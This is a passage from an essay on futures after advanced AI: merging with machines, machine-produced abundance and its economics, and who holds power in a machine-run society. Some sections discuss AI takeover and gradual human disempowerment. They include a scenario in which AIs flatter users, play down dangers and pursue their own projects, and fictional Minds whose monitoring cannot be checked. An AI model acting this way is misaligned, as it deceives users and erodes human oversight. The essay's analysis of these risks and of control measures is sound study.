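If a separate superintelligence is built before people can merge with machines, they will be able to merge with it only if it, or whoever controls it, lets them. Chalmers suggests that its designers might have made it value human enhancement. But then the designers' success in controlling a separate AI, rather than merging, would have kept people in control.

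Competition could also make merging hard to refuse. Suppose two people want the same job, and one merges to get ahead. The other then has to merge too. Their chances are the same as before, but each now has an implant and a subscription. They both agreed to merge, but they may not have wanted this result.

Pressure to adopt a technology doesn't by itself make the technology bad. Almost everyone needs to read to get by, and reading makes people freer. But a merged person who comes to distrust her machine part may be unable to manage without it, whereas a reader can drop a newspaper she distrusts. Weak evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on machines. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Afterward, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Only nineteen doctors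 took part, and the patients before and after differed. In classroom studies, calculators improved students' skills, but a student can give back a calculator without losing any memories, and a merged person who gave up her machine part might lose some of hers.

### The five questions

For integration, the five questions about agency have these answers:

1. **Who chooses to begin?** The first people to merge could choose fairly freely. Later ones would choose under growing pressure, and most people would have no say in whether superhuman AI existed at all.
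2. **Who can steer during the change?** The person can, as long as her biological part sets the aims and can tell when the machine part departs from them. Whoever writes the updates can steer too.
3. **Who has authority afterwards?** It belongs to whoever can alter the machine part, and that may not be the merged person. For people who stayed out, even Vinge's best case offered only kind treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".
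4. **Who can leave or reverse it?** Someone with an early implant could have it taken out. Someone whose memories or neurons had moved into the machine probably couldn't leave without losing part of herself.
5. **Who counts as "we"?** "We" would mean the merged people, and it would include those alive today only if they joined and survived the change with their aims intact.

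## Abundance produced and managed by machines

People who do not want to merge with machines may prefer machine-run abundance, in which they stay as they are and machines do the work. How well they would live depends on how much the machines produce and how much of it reaches each person.

### Cheap necessities and unlimited wants

The abundance in this scenario is usually called post-scarcity. In its weak form, only necessities such as food, clothing, shelter and basic medicine become nearly free, while in its strong form every want is met. Fortune quotes Musk promising the strong form, a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income".

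Rich countries have already partly reached the weak form of abundance. Americans spend roughly a tenth of their disposable income on food, compared with more than a fifth around 1930. Housing and medical care have not become cheap in the same way, but nothing inherent to them prevents it.

The strong form of abundance is impossible. If two people each want to be richer than the other, at least one will be disappointed however much the robots make. Land in a particular place is limited, and so are top-floor apartments, though Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* jokes that everyone will live the good life "in a penthouse, of course". Original objects are limited too, such as Vermeer's paintings, of which fewer than forty are known. Other people's attention may be the scarcest of all. If everyone alive wanted one minute with the same singer, she would need about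 15,000 years.

Machines could supply substitutes, such as a perfect copy of a painting, a simulated beach or an AI companion that always listens. Many people might be content with these, but a copy wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the original. As everything else got cheaper, people would have more money left to bid for the few things machines can't make, so those would probably become more expensive.

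### From Keynes to "universal high income"

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting such needs makes them superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected humanity to meet its absolute needs, or come close, within a hundred years if there were no major wars or major increase in population.

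He relied on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also rising by over 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He expected people to then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

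Income per head in Britain and the United States is now within the range Keynes predicted, yet people with jobs there typically work about twice his fifteen hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That can't be the whole explanation, because well-paid professionals could afford shorter hours and often work the longest. The desire to be ahead of others probably explains some of it, as do new things to want, such as cheap flights. Even a fivefold rise in income has not made work optional for most people.

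In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec imagined an economy in which robots ran the farms and factories while people earned their living by entertaining one another. He saw a problem that Keynes had not considered, which was that money would flow to the robot industries and little would come back, because robots don't buy entertainment. In the extreme case, the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could pay for.

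The industries' owners would still receive and spend dividends. But Moravec doubted that voters would tolerate depending on a hereditary class of owners. He expected them to tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions, starting with the old and gradually lowering the retirement age. "So, we will retire the entire human race", he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*.

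Moravec described a version of the weak form. Robot services would be cheap but not free, incomes would be finite, and communities that taxed companies too heavily would drive them away. He compared this future to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money supports the citizens and foreigners do much of the work. These countries show that people can live comfortably on income they haven't earned. But the foreigners don't get the same benefits, so a rich economy does not automatically provide for everyone in it.

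The novelist Iain M. Banks went further in his stories about the Culture, a civilisation spread across the galaxy. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), he describes automated factories, human labour indistinguishable from a hobby, and a society where "the only real value is sentimental value". He also addresses the shortage of land. The matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 ring-shaped habitats, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area, or 30,000 Earths' worth in total. He admits that building them would require materials far beyond anything we can realistically imagine.

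Some wants go unmet even in the Culture. A private starship is a status symbol for people who crave power, and most of them have to make do with ruling others in virtual reality. Others need to feel useful, which is hard in a society without necessary work. Banks's notes show that an author free to invent any technology still couldn't make the strong form work, though they aren't evidence that a society like the Culture could exist.

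Musk has used the phrase "universal high income" since 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, notes that Musk has said little about how it would work. In a post on 16 April 2026, Musk said that cheques from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He said they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods far more than the money supply grew. But he has also predicted that money will become irrelevant, which would make the cheques pointless.

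*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* quotes the post and treats its forecast about inflation as possible but naive. If total spending doubled while output tripled, prices would fall by a third on average. But people would spend part of their cheques on land and other things that robots can't produce, and those prices could still rise. People who lost their jobs early would also need the money before robots had made many other things cheap.

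At the White House on 29 September, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). Cheaper care would help, but the reporter had a point, because a country can spend a great deal on care without providing it to everyone. Stanciuc notes that the United States spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, nearly twice the average of comparable countries, yet Americans die about 3.7 years earlier and 26.7 million of them had no insurance throughout 2025.

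Keeping the promise would also require a much larger economy. If the US government paid everyone $90,000 a year, about what the country now produces per person, the payments would use up the entire output. If taxpayers were willing to give up a quarter of output for the payments, the economy would have to be four times as large.

### How fast machines could multiply

Today, a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add to output. In a standard textbook model, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, but twice as many machines wear out. Repairs eventually use up all investment, and growth stops unless technology improves.

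If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. Output would depend on capital alone:

Y = AK

Here Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. People save a share s of output and invest it in new capital, while a share δ of the existing capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by sAK − δK each year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − δ, and output grows at the same rate.

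A is easier to understand through its inverse, the ratio of capital to yearly output. In an example from a technical note by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, A is 0.5 when a dollar of yearly output takes two dollars' worth of machines. The table assumes that the saving rate is 30% and that 5% of capital wears out each year. The last column shows the saving rate needed just to replace worn-out capital.

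| Capital compared with yearly output | A | Yearly growth | Output after 30 years | Saving rate that gives no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times | 1/3 | 5% | 4.3 times as large | 15% |
| Twice | 1/2 | 10% | 17 times as large | 10% |
| Equal | 1 | 25% | About 800 times as large | 5% |

Rich countries have capital, including buildings, worth roughly three times their yearly output. With that ratio, even a fully automated economy would grow only 5% a year, which is fast for a rich country but slower than China grew for decades. To grow 25% a year, an economy would need machines whose yearly output equals their own value. The fourfold growth needed for the $90,000 payments would take about 28 years at 5% and just over six at 25%.

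Growth also depends on saving, so if people retired and consumed more of the output, the economy would grow more slowly. In the first row, an economy that consumed 85% of its output wouldn't grow at all.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reviews and combines several models of this kind. If technology also keeps raising A, growth speeds up, so that the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. The limited supply of land and other natural resources, which now receive less than 5% of income, would slow this down. If their share were 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, growth would settle at about 20% a year under full automation, compared with 1.5% without it. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too.

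Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use kept pace with output, that margin would last about 175 years at 5% growth a year and less than 40 years at 25%.

### Tasks that resist automation

All of this assumes that machines can do everything. Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours of work and robots take over 900 of them at no cost. The same builders can finish ten times as many houses. Faster robots couldn't raise that number, because people would still have to do the other 100 hours. If robots took over 990 hours, the builders could finish up to a hundred times as many houses.

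Ten hours per house of work that is hard to automate can therefore matter more than hundreds of hours that are easy to automate. Non-technical obstacles can also prevent automation. A law might require a human inspector, or buyers might insist on meeting a human architect.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work might include producing energy and food. Output can't keep growing without ever more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. He shows that machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work, after which output would grow as fast as computing power.

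The proof has two premises. Machines must be able to do each kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and computing power must keep growing without limit. People who think AGI will bring abundance quickly usually accept the first premise and give less attention to the second. The second matters because a machine that can do a job may still be too expensive to use for it.

Robots that control farms and power stations also need energy and hardware. Restrepo treats energy and computing as one bundle, which simplifies the model but obscures whether power stations can expand as fast as data centres. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews work by Restrepo, by Trammell and Korinek, and by others, concludes that forecasts of output after AGI are "radically assumption-sensitive".

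### What happens to wages

Bottlenecks slow growth but benefit the people who work in them. When robots can do everything except the last 100 hours of building a house, builders can charge a great deal for those hours. If robots then learn to do that work too, builders can charge no more than the robots cost.

Suppose people and robots are perfect substitutes, so that each worker adds the same amount to output however many robots there are. Wages then stay the same. If people initially produce 60% of output and the robots' production grows by 25% a year, the workers' share of output falls below 2% after 20 years, because the robots' production has grown while wages haven't.

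Wages could do better than this. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have different skills from existing workers, both groups gain by trading, and the existing workers' total wages rise, although wages in some occupations may fall.

Wages could also fall, because investors may put their money into robots instead of the tools that make workers such as carpenters more productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, a third of the income in the sector where people work goes to the owners of the equipment they use. Once robots are profitable to build, wages in this example rise only if technology raises workers' productivity more than half as fast as it raises robots' efficiency.

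A fixed supply of land makes things worse for workers, because the robots need land too. Suppose again that land receives 5% of income and that people and robots are perfect substitutes. If their combined number grows a thousandfold and technology does not change, the wage falls by about 29%.

Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, which he expects to be higher on average than before AGI, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero. In his model, a person's work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. His results differ from Trammell and Korinek's gloomier cases partly because his basic model includes only people and computing resources, and nothing, such as land, that more machines would make scarcer.

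Labour's share of income would not vanish as soon as AGI arrived. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. By those figures, the world's computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Data centres have expanded a lot since, and a machine may need less than a brain's worth of computing to do someone's job. But if it needed anything close to that, computing capacity would have to multiply many times over before most income went to its owners, because there are about eight billion human brains.

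Some people would probably keep their jobs because customers want a human. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Restrepo is less sure about therapists and doctors. He asks whether anyone would refuse to let an AI with superhuman medical skill treat a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". He is probably right about the child, but a parish that wants a priest wouldn't accept an AI just because it did the job equally well. The remaining work would mostly provide things that stay scarce even when machines make goods abundant, such as other people's attention.

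### Hanson's copied minds

An economy could also produce vast amounts and still leave almost everyone working for low pay. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes such an economy, in which the workers are whole brain emulations of particular people. Anyone who owns a good emulation can copy it as easily as other software, and the economy might double in size about every month.

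Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and its work earns $100,000. Making more copies is then very profitable, so people will keep making them until competition lowers the pay for that work to about $1,000. A human doing the same job can't charge much more.

With a trillion copies each earning $1,000, wages alone would total about eight times current world output. But average income per mind, counting only these wages, would be less than a tenth of what it is today. Economists since Thomas Malthus have known that population growth can use up the gains from higher output. In human history this took generations because people had to raise children, but copies are fully educated adults as soon as someone starts them.

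The copies needn't be miserable, since a large simulated house costs very little to run. But they have to keep working to pay for their hardware, so their world is not post-scarcity. Biological humans might do much better if they owned land or shares in the companies, because their wealth could grow with the economy, but those who had only their labour to sell would struggle to earn a living.

Keynes's conclusion depends on his assumption that population would not grow much. In Banks's fictional Culture, a custom that each person bears one child keeps the population under control. Machine-run abundance would probably need a similar limit on the number of any machines with a claim to an income. Ordinary robots have no such claim, so people could share the robots' output among themselves.

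### Adoption, profits and jobs in 2026

The growth models describe an economy in which machines do all the work. The evidence from 2026 comes from companies that have added AI to offices still staffed by people, so it can show whether automation is spreading but gives little indication of where it will end.

The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Both were published in August 2026. That is quick for a business technology, but almost four-fifths of firms reported no use, and a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as much as one that has automated its warehouse.

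Large companies have gone further. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Flat profits are compatible with growing abundance for at least two reasons. New technologies often require years of investment in training and reorganisation before they pay off. Competition can also pass the gains to customers as lower prices, leaving profits unchanged. Moravec expected common goods in his robot economy to be too cheap to be very profitable. The simplest explanation, however, is that AI hasn't yet saved most of these firms much money.

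The Stanford study *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is some evidence that companies are replacing junior work. Keynes called it "technological unemployment" when jobs disappear faster than the economy finds new uses for labour, and he expected it to be temporary. It is too early to tell whether this gap will be. The gap also doesn't show that goods are becoming plentiful, because a firm can hire fewer graduates without producing more.

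Musk himself pointed out in September that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong, which suggests that machines have not yet taken over much of the work. The Free Press Journal contrasts his promise with an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by only about 1% by 2035. Acemoglu's 2024 calculation assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of work within ten years. If machines become able to do nearly everything, that assumption and the estimate based on it will no longer hold.

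Trials of basic income are also limited evidence of how a universal high income would work. Rogelberg counts 163 pilot programmes in the United States and reports that recipients spent more on basic needs and generally kept their jobs. But they lived in an economy that still needed workers, and the money came from outside the experiment. A universal high income would have to come from the machines' output, through taxes or shares that the machines' owners might resist handing over.

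A steady fall in the price of necessities, including housing and medical care, relative to ordinary incomes would be better evidence of abundance. For the growth model, the key measure is how much human work still goes into making a robot, including work in the mines, chip factories and power stations that production depends on.

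## Who decides in a society run by machines

An economy run by machines could give everyone a good income and still leave most people with no say in how it works. Somebody has to decide what the machines make, who gets it, and what the machines must never do. That could be the public, a few owners, or the machines themselves. People could also gradually lose control of these decisions without choosing to give it up.

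*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Five of them fit these arrangements fairly well.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Collective command | People together, with machines carrying out their decisions | Egalitarian utopia; enslaved god, if its controllers answer to everyone |
| Ownership by a few | Whoever owns or controls the machines | Enslaved god, if its controllers answer to nobody; libertarian utopia, if most property ends up in few hands |
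| Benevolent machine rule | Machines, for people's good | Benevolent dictator; protector god |
| Drift | Machines, though nobody chose this | None |

The "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that people confine and use to produce enormous wealth. It appears twice because the same machine could serve a parliament or a single family. In the egalitarian utopia, people have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. In the libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. The protector god makes people happy and lets them feel in control, although they are not, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

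Two more of the twelve scenarios are partial cases of machine rule. A "gatekeeper" AI prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans around, who hate their situation. In the other five scenarios, either AI has replaced humanity or nobody has built a superintelligence.

Tegmark's scenarios mostly describe outcomes rather than how a society reaches them, so none is a case of drift. A society could drift into any of the bad ones and several of the pleasant ones.

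### Government by Minds

Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture is the best-known picture of benevolent machine rule, although it is formally a direct democracy. Banks writes that anyone may propose a vote on any issue, and that every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub, the AI that runs a habitat, then usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have no executive power. Starships are run by AIs called Minds, and the humans aboard rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even the most arrogant ship at least pretends to listen to them.

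If a Hub ignored a vote, the citizens could not enforce it. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* points out that a Mind controls every function of its ship or habitat and monitors all the inhabitants. The inhabitants can tell it to stop listening to their conversations, and it appears to obey, but they cannot check. They have less power than the residents of the advised city, who could at least switch their adviser off for a month.

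The Culture's citizens can leave, which gives them some protection. Before a war, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that voted against declared itself neutral and kept its ships and Minds, and many of its members never came back. But a person who leaves alone loses access to the Culture's technology, and the Culture supervises her new life and reserves the right to interfere.

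Banks explained the Minds' good behaviour by saying that earlier AIs designed them to enjoy existence and to find the universe interesting. He thought it quite possible that real AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them. That possibility is not enough to justify handing over a government, and a novelist can simply decide that the arrangement works. Banks also believed that a good planned economy needs "the continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry", which the Culture's humans hardly seem to provide.

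Planning without such participation might also fail for a practical reason. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions even for a distant future full of advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib argue that much of what people want is tacit and only comes out when they choose between real products at real prices, so even a planner with unlimited computing power would lack this information. An AI that watched everyone as closely as the Minds do could probably guess a lot of it, but people who shop with their own money don't have to be watched. They also direct the machines a little with every purchase, a kind of collective command that gives a rich person more say than a poor one.

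### When a few people own the machines

Ownership could become concentrated even if nobody stole or cheated. Suppose a public fund owns half of all machines and pays out its entire income, while private owners hold the other half and reinvest enough for their capital to grow by 10% a year. After 30 years, the private half is more than 17 times as large as it was at the start, and the fund's share has fallen from 50% to about 5%. The public still gets the same payments, but the private owners now have nearly all the machines and most of the money available for lobbying. The fund could prevent this by reinvesting as much as the private owners do, which would mean smaller payments at the start.

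Goldstein and Salib think that people worry too much about early owners keeping control. Wages rose and democracies built welfare states, even though Marx had predicted that capital would pile up in a few hands and workers would suffer. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had huge early advantages, but neither dominates its world market today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that grows too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

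This comparison is flawed because owners needed the labor of Marx's workers, who could strike, and governments wanted them as soldiers. Goldstein and Salib's own example of a happy surprise, the 19th-century coal miner giving way to the 20th-century ultrasound technician, involves new work for humans. They also defend democracy because it makes promises of redistribution credible, which reduces the chance of revolution. If machines did the policing, owners would have less reason to fear a revolution and so less reason to make such promises. Outsiders would also find it harder to invent substitutes if the best inventors were machines owned by the incumbents.

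Moravec also thought that in a completely free market, robot companies would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage in which he compares people in such a market to the South American marsupials that died out after competitors arrived from the north. He expected voters to impose taxes, which he thought could keep humans from being priced out, "perhaps for a long while".

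### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and injured many more, described a drift into dependence on machines in a manifesto that the Washington Post published in 1995. He predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a book by Kurzweil before he noticed who had written it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but acknowledged some merit in the reasoning.

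Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a much more careful version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has roughly six steps:

1. States, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these institutions on their side partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also do so without trying, because a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs staff, and a culture needs people to pass it on.
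3. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people.
4. Competition rewards the institutions that replace people fastest, since a company or army that waits for human approval falls behind.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Wealth buys political influence, for example, and governments and media shape what people want.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all three, perhaps permanently, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

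The second step is the most original. People tend to credit elections and rights for how governments treat them, but they have never seen how well those would protect them if nobody needed their work. History gives the idea some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after it had needed millions of them to fight and make weapons. But slavery shows that needing people's work doesn't always lead rulers to treat them well, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation for people's rights.

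Step 4 depends on how hard institutions compete. Few companies and states are at the front of AI development, and a small number of competitors can sometimes agree to stop. It also depends on whether anything interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. People losing influence would still have some, and might use it to slow things down. They would be more likely to do this if they lost their jobs than if they only stopped reading the laws their representatives had asked an AI to write.

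### Power that moves instead of vanishing

The fullest reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that accepts much of the worry but disagrees about where it leads. If people earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because an owner can let her AI make money unsupervised and keep the profits. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half. People with money would also remain the main customers for films, news and everything else that shapes a culture, even if AI produced all of it.

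On this view, most people could lose a great deal of power, but some humans would gain it. The leaders of the biggest states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. The notes include one person's guess, made after a couple of days' thought, that everybody losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

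This is a good objection to the sixth step, but not much comfort to anyone outside the small group. It also depends heavily on what it means to "own" something. Someone whose AI makes every investment and reinvests all the profits is rich on paper, but she may have no idea how her money is being used. If she can't understand the accounts or find a more honest AI, her ownership gives her little control. Legal ownership could also be less secure than it seems. An economy that changed completely every few years might leave ordinary savers holding shares in the wrong companies, and states have taken property from groups too weak to resist.

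*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a scenario in which everyone does lose power. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and their customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People come to accept AIs spending some resources on their own projects. Those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority with a shrinking share of the wealth. The scenario requires a great many people to ignore good evidence for years, as people have done before, but it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or evil.

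### Oil states and pensioners

Votes and property might still give people power after their work is no longer needed. Two groups already live on money that doesn't depend on their work, so their experience provides a rough test.

Citizens of oil states are the more discouraging case. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its people, so it has less reason to bargain with them. Kuwait supports its citizens generously and had an elected parliament for most of the period after 1963, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who also lost their claim to most of the benefits.

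Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans kept the right to vote, but their claim to the dividend was weaker than many had thought.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and in 2011 reported no such effect. The safest conclusion is that the institutions a country had before the oil money arrived matter a lot. This is encouraging for today's democracies if they act before machines take over most work.

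But oil states are a milder case, because their rulers still need soldiers, foreign workers and engineers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with an army of machines would not have that problem. Humans also run every oil state, so the comparison can show only how power might concentrate among people, not whether machines would end up with it.

Pensioners have political power even though their countries no longer need their work. The United States and Britain both spend heavily on them. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. In every year but one since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by whichever is highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5%.

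Pensioners owe part of their success to conditions that a machine economy would lack. Workers pay for pensions knowing that they will be old themselves, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. Machines won't grow old, and the owner of a thousand factories doesn't expect to live on the public payment one day. Pensioners have also already paid in, while a child born after the end of work never would have. On the other hand, pensioners are a minority, and in a fully automated society almost every voter would depend on the payments. That majority ought to win every election on the subject, but it would get the money only if the government could still make the owners pay.

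### Better institutions and built-in controls

AI might also make democracy work better. *Building Political Superintelligence* sets three tasks: using AI to make citizens smarter, having it represent them faithfully, and governing it effectively. For the first, it cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg on American newspapers. Where the press covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about the candidates and voted less by party, and their legislators worked harder. An AI that could explain how a 900-page bill would affect one family might do more to inform citizens than any newspaper.

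Even if every citizen had an AI to represent her, a company with a thousand AIs pursuing one goal would coordinate more easily than a million people whose AIs pursued different goals. Citizens would still need parties, unions or something similar to act together. They would also need to know that an AI explaining a bill to them wasn't working for the company that wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are optimistic about control for a different reason. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, and to keep it under tight control. An operator can control a system without understanding everything it does. She can audit it, monitor it, give it access only to what a task requires (the "least privilege" rule in computer security), and install a circuit breaker that halts it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing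 share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

This would at least partly prevent step 3 of the disempowerment argument, because institutions would still need people for supervision. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe three stages, which are inventing a method, building useful products on it, and slowly changing how people and organisations operate. Each stage takes time, which governments could use to set rules. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly object to writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions.

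*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. The more serious problem here is that people could also lose control slowly, as they would in a hospital that took fifteen years to hand its decisions to AI. Competition would also press companies to remove a human supervisor once she no longer caught mistakes often enough to be worth the delay. Laws could require companies to keep her, as aviation rules require pilots, but she would need real knowledge and the power to say no.

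Keeping people in charge isn't always better for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. This argument is reasonable for medical treatment, but much less so for decisions about who controls the AI, because a mistake there could leave people unable to correct later ones.

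### Something to do all day

Even people who kept full control might have nothing that needed doing. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, nearly everybody lost their jobs when a factory closed around 1930. Researchers found that the villagers had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many library books as before. The villagers were also poor and anxious, so this doesn't show what life without work would be like for people with a good income. Most retired people with enough money seem to manage well.

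Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) argues that the problem would go much further than jobs. In a world of "shallow redundancy", nobody needs to work, but people still have reason to cook, exercise and bring up children. With "deep redundancy", they have no practical reason to do those things either, because a drug gives the benefits of exercise and a robot is a better parent. Bostrom thinks people could still live good lives in such a world. They could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. Some purposes would come from other people, such as a friend who wants you in particular to sing at her wedding.

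John Danaher, who worried that people would turn into passive moral patients, proposes a way out in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that machines would cut the link between what humans do and what happens in the world. He considers a "cyborg utopia", where people merge with machines to stay useful, but prefers a "virtual utopia", where they give up on being useful and devote themselves to games in a very broad sense. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Chess players today fit that definition, since a phone could find better moves, and chess is more popular than ever.

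Games can give people skill, friendship and a reason to get up. They wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to cure a disease, and Banks's citizens get a vicarious sense of usefulness from the Culture's good works elsewhere. Games also don't change who holds power. People could be absorbed in tournaments they organised themselves while machines or owners decided everything else. Governing could keep a real purpose after machines had taken over production, because what a society should aim for depends partly on what its members want. But it would be just another game if their decisions had no effect.

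### Where this leaves people

The five questions about agency have different answers under each arrangement:

| Question | Collective command | Ownership by a few | Benevolent machine rule | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to begin? | Voters, if they get a say before developers go ahead | The owners | Whoever builds the governing machines | Nobody; each organisation chooses only its own next step |
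| Who can steer during the change? | The public, through taxes, audits and limits on AI | Owners, and governments while they can still overrule them | The builders, until the machines take over | Fewer people each year |
| Who has authority afterwards? | The public | The owners | The machines, even if people vote | People in law, machines in practice |
| Who can leave or reverse it? | The public, while enough people could run the essentials | The owners; others would risk their income | Individuals, if the machines allow it | Perhaps nobody, without great hardship |
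| Who counts as "we"? | Everyone with a vote | The owners and anyone they choose to support | Everyone the machines care about | Everyone in name |

"Everyone with a vote" might come to include machines. Goldstein and Salib think the political order will have to include AIs in some way, but they warn that voters who are easy to copy could break it. Roughly 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If a copied mind cost $1,000 a year to run, as in the earlier example of Hanson's economy, anyone with $155 billion a year could run one for each of those voters. Giving AIs no votes would avoid this, but if some of them turned out to be conscious, humans would be in the position of the masters in the republican example, however kindly they treated the AIs.

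## Sudden transcendence: knowledge that speeds its own growth

Sudden transcendence, unlike merging with machines or living on what they produce, would lead to a world that writers cannot describe.

The case for sudden transcendence usually merges three claims that each need their own support: that knowledge grows faster and faster, that capability rises with it, and that the result is beyond human understanding. Knowledge doesn't always bring capability. Astronomers know in some detail how the Sun will die, but they can't prevent it. Capability can also come first, as when engineers built useful steam engines long before physicists could explain them.

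Great capability doesn't have to be incomprehensible either. A nuclear power station would have astonished a physicist in 1850, but she could have learned how it works in a few years. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer's staff collectively do. Sudden transcendence requires a result that no group of people could understand, or at least not in time for it to matter.

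### Does knowledge double every 12 hours?

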